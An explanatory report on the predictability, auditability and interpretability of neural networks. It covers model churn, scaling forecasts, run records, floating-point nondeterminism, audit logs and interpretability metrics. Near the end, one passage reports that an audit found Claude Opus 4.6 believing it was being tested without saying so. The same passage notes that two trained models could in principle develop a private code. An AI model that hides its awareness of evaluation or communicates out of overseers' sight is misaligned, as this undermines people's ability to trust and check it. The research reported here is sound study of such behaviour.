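Predictions differed less between larger networks when those networks were also more accurate. For breast ultrasound, a larger design raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 percentage points. Where the larger design was no more accurate, overall disagreement hardly changed. Unanimous predictions were still sometimes wrong.

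Companies call this kind of disagreement between an old and a new model "churn", and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can disrupt other systems that use the predictions. It also undermines the predictability that Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare to legal precedent. A lender could retrain its model over a weekend and on Monday refuse an applicant it would have approved on Friday, even though neither her circumstances nor the model's accuracy had changed.

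Rudin sees an advantage in having several equally accurate models to choose from, but has also worked on this problem. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose correcting outliers in the data, correcting models that are biased around a particular case, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree. The lender could then train a single interpretable model on the reconciled predictions. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest keeping several networks and referring patients to a doctor when the networks disagree.

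### New conditions

The data a model receives in use may also differ from its training data, which Doyle and colleagues call "dataset shift". This can happen because the people or the sensors are different. For example, a lender might train its model on loans from prosperous years and use it in a recession. The lender's forecasts of the model's mistakes would also become less accurate, because they too are based on data from prosperous years. The fall in ADeLe's score from 0.84 to 0.75 on new benchmarks is a mild case of the same problem.

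### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

Developers can forecast a larger model's training loss fairly well before they pay to train it. For a language model, this loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. The loss follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in the model's size or training data reduces the loss by roughly the same proportion. If one tenfold increase reduced the loss from 3.0 to 2.7, developers would expect the next to reduce it to about 2.4.

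Specific abilities are harder to forecast, partly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of these tasks. At 90% per step it will solve 35%, and at 99% it will solve 90%. Steady improvement on the steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

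According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better scoring removes only some of the irregularities. Performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow, and on others it gets worse before it improves.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) analysed existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as training loss falls. Performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The other cases may follow more complicated patterns. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a method that does not assume a fixed formula, but acknowledges that reliably predicting task performance remains a challenge.

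Some results are more encouraging. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Owen, which found that performance on two large benchmarks follows an S-shaped curve and that forecasts improve when they draw on more models. Both benchmarks combine many tasks, so irregularities in single tasks may partly cancel out. Such a curve would be less help to a developer who wanted to know whether the next model could do one particular thing, such as find security flaws in software.

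*Small-Scale Experiments* also cites evidence that models with the same training loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even if they differ in size or architecture. This lets developers learn about one model by testing another that has reached the same loss. But if the next model will have a lower loss than any existing one, developers have no equivalent model to test. They can then forecast its loss accurately without knowing what it will be able to do.

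## What can be recorded of a run, and can the run be repeated?

People who could not have predicted a model's decision may still be able to check it afterwards if someone kept a good enough record. Suppose an applicant who was refused a loan complains to an ombudsman two years later. A record of the run would show an investigator what information the model received and what it produced. If she could also repeat the run, she could change one detail of the application and see whether the applicant would have got the loan.

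Anyone can repeat the lender's scoring calculation on paper from a record of the two inputs, the two weights and the cut-off. A large neural network requires a much longer record, and even a complete one does not guarantee that a second run will give the same result.

### What a full record would contain

A full record of a run would cover how the model was made as well as what it did during the run. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the sizes involved. FineWeb, a collection of web text for training language models, contains up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes up 44 terabytes. The language model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, which would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each.

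| Part of the record | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| Training data | Up to 44 terabytes for FineWeb |
| Order of the training examples | Very little, if the code can recreate it from a seed |
| Code, settings and software versions | Little |
| Random seeds | A few bytes each |
| Weights | About 2 terabytes for each saved copy of a model the size of Kimi K2 |
| Inputs and outputs of a run | A few kilobytes per page of text |
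| Intermediate states of a run | About 300 megabytes per 1,000 tokens for Qwen3-8B |
| Human actions | Little, but someone usually has to write them down |

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The same generator produces the same sequence from the same seed, so a developer can shuffle the training data and recreate the order later without storing it.

For every token, Qwen3-8B passes 4,096 values (its intermediate states) from each of its 36 layers to the next, and storing them takes about 0.3 megabytes. A lender that ran a million applications of 1,000 tokens each would need about 300 terabytes for these values, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the applications themselves. If the runs can be repeated exactly, the lender can recompute the values instead of storing them.

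Discarding the training data is unsafe even if the weights are kept because, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, weights contain no links back to the data that produced them. An auditor who discovered that a network relied on addresses could not tell from the weights which old loans in the training data caused this.

### Why an identical run can give a different answer

Rounding in computer arithmetic may cause a language model to give different answers to the same question, even when random choice is turned off and the model always picks the most likely word.

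Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates the problem with a system that keeps only three. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which such a system has to store as 1,250. Because rounding happens at every step, the total can depend on the order of addition. Ordinary computers keep more digits but have the same problem:

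(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first calculation, the computer rounds away the 0.1 when it adds it to a much larger number. In the second, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The lab also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact answer was zero.

A language model calculates a huge number of sums for every token. Rounding differences in these sums are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may change too.

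A graphics processor (GPU) divides work among many cores. The lab found that the programs that run language models rarely add in each core's result as soon as that core finishes, which could change the order of addition between runs. Engineers often blame GPUs for differences between runs, but the lab concluded that this kind of addition isn't the main cause. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, the results were identical.

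The order of addition changes because of other users. A server saves time by processing several people's requests together in a batch. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see and so cannot record.

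To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random choice turned off. It got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical.

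The lab then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch. After this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The lab had not tried hard to make the new software fast, so a time below 42 seconds may be possible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for running language models, builds on this work.

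Even with the fix, values may differ on another GPU or software version, so the record has to include both. A customer who rents a model also depends on the provider to install the fix.

A lender may not need runs to repeat exactly. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace agree, because Queens is part of New York City. Similarly, two runs might word a refusal differently but refuse the same applicant. The lender would want to know how often the decision changes, which the Feynman experiment did not measure.

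Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, one program often generates the answers while another adjusts the weights. The two programs can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same answer. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's rewards collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When they made the two programs calculate identical probabilities, training went smoothly without the correction.

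### Models that change or disappear

A customer can repeat a run only while the same model is available. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank that adapts an outside provider's language model to answer mortgage questions. One of the bank's customers follows the model's guidance, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the mortgage it recommended is unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and settings it used, and whether anyone had made emergency changes. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, logs and emails.

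The provider may also patch or retrain its model after the bank has started using it. If the model's name stays the same, the bank's log could fail to show the change. If the provider withdraws the model, the bank cannot repeat the run, even with a complete record of the conversation. A bank that downloads the weights can keep its own copy, but one that rents access would need the provider to label every version and keep the old ones available.

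### Deciding what to record

Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording too much can hide what matters from an investigator, and that indiscriminate recording threatens people's privacy. They want records to be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible, and relevant to the people who will review them. An applicant, a regulator and an engineer may therefore need different records of the same decision.

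Their framework, reviewability, comes from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts that review these decisions usually ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was. For example, an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision into four stages, each with its own records:

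| Stage | What it includes | Example of a record for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, buying products or services | Why the lender wanted a model and what risks it considered |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Which past loans it used and how the model performed |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The application, the model's output and what the loan officer did with it |
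| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What an auditor found and what the lender changed |

A reviewer could examine the imaginary mortgage bank's choice of inputs and training data without understanding its network. The reviewer would learn that the network received addresses, but not how much they affected its output. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", where staff fail to record something because they don't realize a reviewer might need it.

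Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* puts more emphasis on the links between records, and on their links to the goals of the people governing the system. An auditor should be able to start from the lender's −3 and find out who decided to penalise missed payments and why. Kroll found gaps between the available tools and the requirements in AI principles and policy documents from around the world.

Following these links does not show that anyone made a good decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish relationships between things such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. Another definition concerns whether each element "establishes its reason for existing". The paper argues that these definitions already imply some kind of justification, but that none of the tools it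 examined assesses whether the justification is adequate. A lender could have a complete trail from a refusal to a manager's signature even if the manager signed without reading anything.

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) is about decisions that pass through several connected systems. Decision provenance means recording the chain of inputs that leads to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects. Suppose a credit agency wrongly reports a missed payment to a firm that estimates risk, and a lender refuses a loan based on the firm's estimate. The lender's own log would be accurate but would not reveal the mistake. An investigator would need to know where the estimate came from, how the firm calculated it and who else received it.

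This requires cooperation between organisations that may not want to share their records. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, notes that earlier researchers had described what should be traceable but had not mapped where tracing fails in a large, deployed recommendation system.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight recorder. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), it would record the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This may work for a robot that follows written rules, but a neural network's internal states would be about as hard to understand as its weights.

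In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder can store sensor readings, camera images, sound, text commands, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. It can also store the position the software commanded for each moving part and the position the part reached. This would help an investigator tell a faulty motor from a faulty command.

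Data can flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it used its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, so investigators need to retrieve the data before the robot overwrites it.

The only operational data the draft requires are times and a checksum. It lets the manufacturer choose whether to record the rest, including decisions and the reasons for them. The checksum, a short code calculated from the entry, helps detect accidental damage. It does not use cryptography, so someone who deliberately changed an entry could calculate a matching checksum.

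### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. Ojewale and colleagues say the purpose is to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its legal obligations.

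Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who verified the results. The article has no such list for credit scoring, so when the rules begin to apply in December 2027, providers will have to work out which events are relevant. It also does not require runs to be repeatable.

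### A record for every training example

Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, present FG-Trac, a system that lets people check how their own data contributed to a model. It relies on hash functions, which turn any piece of data into a short code. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different code. FG-Trac works in five steps:

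1. *Identify.* It replaces each person's identifier with a hash.
2. *Log.* It records whether each example was for training, validation or testing, and keeps a log of times, costs, model versions and important events.
3. *Estimate influence.* At selected points in training, it estimates how much each example helps or hinders the model on other examples.
4. *Seal.* It hashes the log entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. It publishes this code on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to change unnoticed.
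5. *Verify.* When an authorised person asks about an example, FG-Trac retrieves its entries and recalculates the final code. If the result differs from the published code, the system withholds the entries and warns of possible tampering.

The pairing in the fourth step makes checking quick. To verify one of eight entries, an auditor needs only that entry and three other hashes.

FG-Trac estimates influence from gradients, which describe how the loss on an example would change if each weight increased slightly. It multiplies the gradients of two examples weight by weight, adds the products, and then sums these totals over all the selected points in training. Suppose a model has two weights and two loans have gradients of (2, −1) and (3, 1). The total is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. A positive total means a small step to reduce the loss on one loan also reduces it on the other. If the second gradient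 were (−1, 2), the total would be −4, and a small step to reduce the loss on one loan would increase it on the other.

Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on a standard set of small images and two sets of brain scans:

| Training data | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Size of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 images | 9.31 seconds | 9.47 seconds | 1,199 MB |
| Scans of 871 people (autism study) | 0.53 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 1,072 MB |
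| Scans of 582 people (ADHD study) | 0.28 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 479 MB |

Accuracy and the time needed to make a prediction from a brain scan hardly changed. But the records can be large. The 60,000 images take up about 184 megabytes uncompressed, and their records are more than six times as big.

The influence estimates for the images made sense. A picture of a deer had a strong positive influence on other deer (scores of about 9 to 12) and a weak negative influence on frogs, cats and horses (about −1.6). Estimates for people are harder to use. One participant in the ADHD study had a positive influence on 22 others, a negative influence on 36 and a net score of about 7,487, which would probably mean nothing to the participant. A matching code proves that nobody has changed the score since FG-Trac sealed it, but not that the estimate was right.

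Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac cannot stop an operator who bypasses the logging before the system seals the records. Hashing an identifier also gives limited privacy, because anyone who can guess a customer's account number can hash the guess and look for a match. Chen and colleagues matched identifiers to a public dataset to display the deer pictures, which was harmless, but doing the same with medical records would not be.

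### Recording who approved what

FG-Trac tracks data through training, while Ojewale and colleagues also want to record the human decisions around a model. Their free software logs technical events, such as the start of training or a change of settings, and three kinds of human decision: approvals, temporary exemptions from the usual controls, and formal statements, for example that the organisation has a licence for its data. For each decision, the software stores the name of the person responsible, the reason and the versions covered.

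Each entry contains a hash of its own contents combined with the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and a checking program reports the first mismatch. Someone who controls the whole file could defeat this simple version by changing an entry and recalculating the hashes from that point on. Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures or an outside timestamping service for stronger protection. They also point out that the order of events does not establish cause. If complaints began a day after the bank changed its settings, the bank would still need to investigate whether the change caused them.

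### Measuring the quality of a record

There is no accepted score for recordability. Ojewale and colleagues hope that auditability will one day be as measurable as accuracy, but leave this to future research. The existing experiments suggest three separate measures:

| Measure | What to count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Examples with a complete history | All 60,000 images in FG-Trac's test |
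| Integrity | Records that still match their sealed code | All of FG-Trac's records |
| Replay success | Repeated runs with identical output | All 1,000 answers with Thinking Machines Lab's fix |

A perfect result on one measure does not guarantee good results on the others. A log can pass every integrity check but omit the model's version, which would make replay impossible. Coverage also depends on what the designers decided to log. FG-Trac keeps complete histories but does not record why the researchers chose those images, so an investigator could not learn the reason from them.

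### How record-keeping affects people

Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" to describe how organisations reshape their work so they can record it for oversight. One of their examples is an employer that monitors office attendance through staff passes. If the employer keeps records about the monitoring system, employees may learn what it counts, and some may then tap in briefly and leave, a practice known as "coffee badging". The employer may respond by tracking departures too, so records meant to hold it to account can lead to closer surveillance of its staff.

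They surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, from 21 countries:

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It still keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
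| The organisation has to record information it would prefer not to | 16% |
| It fails to record information that it should or would like to | 15% |

Fifty of the 58 respondents who said their organisation had changed considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful, while others said colleagues had become depressed or did less work. One respondent had seen people change large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then change it back after the audit.

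The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the percentages may not apply to organisations in general. But even one case of falsified data matters for tamper-evident logs, because a hash can only reveal changes made after an entry is recorded. If a loan officer enters a false reason for a refusal, the hash won't show that it is false.

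The survey also suggests that organisations have a lot of control over what their overseers can see. In 88% of cases, people inside the organisation helped decide what to record. Only 18% of respondents worried that someone might reuse the records for another purpose. For example, a lender could record how often each loan officer overrules the model so that a regulator can check for discrimination, then use the same figures to discipline officers who overrule it too often.

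Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping as little personal information as possible, restricting access to the logs and recording who looks at them. By default, their software stores hashes of requests and answers, with the option of a short preview. Hashing protects applicants' privacy, but nobody can recover an application from its hash, so an investigator could repeat the run only if the lender had kept the application somewhere else.

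## What makes a neural network a black box, and how is understanding of one measured?

Anyone who downloads Qwen3-8B can read all eight billion of its weights and record every value it computes during a run. Each operation is ordinary arithmetic, but nobody can fully explain how that arithmetic produces a sensible paragraph of English. By contrast, someone with the same access to the lender's scoring rule would understand it within a minute.

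In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the black-box problem to training, where people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of which mechanisms inside a network produce its behaviour.

### Four candidate causes

People usually attribute a neural network's opacity to one of four things: it has many weights, its inputs interact, nobody designed its parts, or it spreads concepts over many neurons. If any one of these were enough by itself, every model with that property would be hard to understand.

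Size is not enough. Nobody could simulate the linear model with 10,000 inputs by hand, but a person can still understand its parts.

Interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the others, does not by itself make a network a black box either. The rule "approve people who have exactly one of these two features" involves an interaction but is simple enough for a child to learn.

Learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. The lender's rule came from a learning algorithm and is perfectly clear, while people designed the climate models that Creel describes and still made them opaque with kludges. But someone chose each part of a designed program for a reason, which an investigator can look for. The philosopher Florian Boge, in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament* (2022), separates not knowing how a model computes its outputs from not knowing what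 it has learned from its data. An ordinary computer simulation can be opaque in the first way, but Boge thinks deep learning adds the second.

Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition of opacity helps explain why philosophers disagree about whether neural networks are black boxes. He called a process opaque to a person if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements. Downloading a network's weights removes the opacity if the weights are the only relevant elements, but not if she must also know what the values inside the network stand for. Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that neural networks are already explainable, are closer to the first view.

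None of the first three causes is sufficient by itself to make a network a black box. But a model with many interacting parts and no record of what they are for is hard to understand even if each part has a single meaning, and much harder if the parts don't.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of a network's computation but not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1, for example, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

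The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network which has more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. Suppose the lender's network has only two neurons with which to track three rare facts about an applicant. It could give each fact its own pattern of values across the two neurons:

| True of the applicant | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for bankruptcy | Reading for divorce |
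|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Divorce | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Lottery win | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bankruptcy and divorce | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A later part of the network gets a reading for a fact by multiplying the two values by that fact's pattern and adding the results. The reading is 1 if that fact alone is true and −0.5 if only one of the others is, and a threshold at zero removes the negative readings. The method fails only when two facts are true at once, as in the last row, where both readings fall to 0.5. This matters little if such applicants are rare.

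An auditor could not understand the network by studying one neuron at a time. Neuron 2's activation is high for divorces and low for lottery wins, and no neuron represents lottery wins alone. A network with thousands of neurons could represent far more patterns than it has neurons, with little overlap between any two patterns.

If networks work this way, researchers have to undo the packing first. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list. They call these entries *features* and hope each has one meaning.

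### Is "black box" the wrong name?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), object to calling neural networks black boxes. Software testers call a program a white box if they can see and change its internals, and by that standard a neural network is a white box to anyone who has its weights. Researchers routinely record all of a network's neurons, rerun the same input with one neuron silenced, and then restore the network. No neuroscientist can do the equivalent with a patient's brain, which is much closer to a black box.

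People can have full access to a neural network without understanding it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have complete access to the Anthropic models they study, yet they describe the activations as lists of raw numbers that are opaque to a human reader. The mortgage bank's programmers would likewise be able to see their network's activations without understanding them.

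Much of the dispute is about words, because each side is right about a different sense of "black box". In one sense, people lack access to a network's internals, and in the other, they don't understand them. But access matters in practice because it allows experiments that would be impossible on a brain, and nearly every measure of how well people understand a network's internals depends on such experiments. Customers who rent a model usually have neither access nor understanding, so for them it is a black box in both senses.

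### Scoring a description

The most direct way to test whether someone understands a neuron is to ask what it responds to, then check the answer. Researchers at OpenAI automated this in 2023:

1. *Collect.* They run the network on a large amount of text and keep passages that strongly activate the neuron.
2. *Describe.* A language model reads those passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of the *Titanic*".
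3. *Predict.* A language model that has only the description predicts the neuron's activation at each word of some other text.
4. *Compare.* The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and tested the descriptions in several ways. In the easiest test, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

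An invented example shows what such a figure leaves open. Suppose a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, but its description is "ships". The judge sees 50 passages that activate the neuron and 50 random ones. It recognises 47 of the first group and correctly rejects 48 of the second:

(47 + 48) / 100 = 95%

Now replace the random passages with 50 about other ships. The judge wrongly accepts 46 of these because they fit the description, and rejects only four:

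(47 + 4) / 100 = 51%

The same description of the same neuron scores 95% when the alternative passages are easy to rule out, but barely above chance when they closely resemble the passages the judge must identify. A detection score therefore means little unless we know which alternatives the judge was given.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron and replaced its activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, these substitutes undid 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could undo. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible substitute could undo 0.008 of that, a description that undid 0.0058 would score 73%, even though 42% of the damage remained. Tigges and colleagues also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything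 in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely to work if the descriptions were vague.

All these scores concern what activates a neuron, which may differ from what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, the Gospel's author is John, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

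Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score a description by how closely a model can rebuild the original activations from it, so no judge has to predict anything. They use the natural-language autoencoder that did not help Karvonen and colleagues' predictors. One language model turns a whole set of activations into a paragraph, a second tries to rebuild the activations from the paragraph alone, and both are trained to improve the score. This training does not directly reward text for being true or readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code, but the researchers found that the paragraphs became more informative as training went on. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 using this method uncovered cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its answers.

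### Removing and replacing parts

A behaviour usually involves many parts of a network, so describing one neuron does not explain it. Researchers call the parts that produce a behaviour, and the connections between them, a *circuit*. To test a proposed circuit, they disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They also disable only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears.

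The result depends on how the researcher disables a neuron. Suppose one neuron in the lender's network has a value close to 5 for every applicant, so it carries almost no information about them. If she sets it to zero, every score could drop by 5 and the network might refuse everyone, which would make the neuron look essential. If she sets it to its average instead, hardly any decisions change. She could also copy in the value from a different applicant, which shows whether the differences between those two people matter.

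The same choice affects a common score for explanations that replace part of a network, such as sparse autoencoders:

share recovered = (loss with the part removed − loss with the replacement) / (loss with the part removed − original loss)

Suppose the original network has a loss of 2.0, and the replacement raises it to 2.5. If setting the part to zero raises the loss to 12, the replacement has recovered (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2) = 95%. If the researcher instead replaces the part with its average value, and the loss rises only to 4, the same replacement has recovered (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2) = 75%.

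Even a score of 95% can hide a serious loss of ability. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit that runs through several layers would need several such replacements. Bushnaq also points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the two look the same on a linear scale.

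Researchers can avoid the replacement, and so remove one source of error, by building circuits from the network's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits this way and found that neurons describe a model's computation with as few active units as sparse autoencoders do. Superposition would otherwise be expected to make such circuits impractical, because they would need too many neurons with too many meanings.

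### Counting the connections in a sparse network

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach and changed the network to make its circuits smaller. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. The sparsest kept about one weight in a thousand, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

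They then gave the networks simple tasks involving Python code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed target, and counted the connections in the remaining circuit. They used this count to measure interpretability, with fewer connections meaning a more interpretable network. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

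One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe in words. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. In another circuit, the network estimated how deeply brackets were nested by averaging over the preceding text. The team correctly predicted from this that a long text would dilute the average and make the estimate wrong.

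The number of connections is a proxy for understanding and has the same weaknesses as the other size measures. A person might find a circuit with 40 connections easier to understand than one with 20 if the neurons in the larger one had obvious meanings. The team also chose simple tasks, so little can be inferred from the counts about how hard the rest of the network would be to understand. These networks needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so hardly anyone would use them as products.

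### The length of a proof

Someone who understands how a network does a task should be able to prove that it does the task well without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using tiny transformers that had to pick the largest number in a short list.

If the list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible lists. A person who understands nothing about the network can still prove exactly how accurate it is by running it on all of them, but this proof is extremely long.

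Suppose she works out that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to. She can check those two steps separately, with 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers to compare for the first and 64 numbers to copy for the second. She still has to allow for the other numbers in the list, which also get some attention and could make the answer wrong, but this takes far less work than trying every list.

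Someone who proves a network's accuracy without running every input list must assume the worst about anything she has not checked. She may be able to prove only that the network is right at least 80% of the time when the true figure is nearly 100%. A good proof is therefore short and guarantees an accuracy close to the real one. Gross and colleagues created 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 networks trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave stronger guarantees.

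This is the strictest of the measures, because a plausible but false explanation of the network will not produce a valid proof. It is also the hardest to apply to large networks. A trained network's weights contain many small irregularities. In practice their effects mostly cancel out, but a proof that does not examine them individually has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. These allowances grow as they pass through the network and can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. No one has a comparable proof for a model like Qwen3-8B, and it is unclear what such a proof should establish, since "writes a good answer" has no mathematical definition.

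### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass a causal test. Suppose the lender's network contains two neurons, A and B, that both switch on when an applicant scores 5 or more, and the network approves anyone who activates either. Disabling just one of them changes no decisions, so a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B each account for all of the network's behaviour. Both circuits get perfect scores, but a test that removes one neuron at a time would suggest that neither neuron matters.

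In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and others found this kind of ambiguity throughout a set of very small networks. The networks computed simple logical functions, so the team could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for one. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could match what went on inside the same network.

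The ambiguity over A and B is harmless to an auditor, because the two neurons use the same information. Ambiguity is more worrying when rival explanations differ on what information the network uses. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in the available examples all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model is relying on a stereotype, and if it stands for "male", the model is translating correctly. Testing on those examples cannot show which explanation is right, but testing on a sentence about a female doctor could.

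Features from sparse autoencoders are also ambiguous because researchers choose the number of features. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this choice to a knob that sets the resolution. A short list of features is coarse but easier to understand, while a longer one reveals finer distinctions. This flexibility is useful, but it means there is no single correct count of the concepts in a network.

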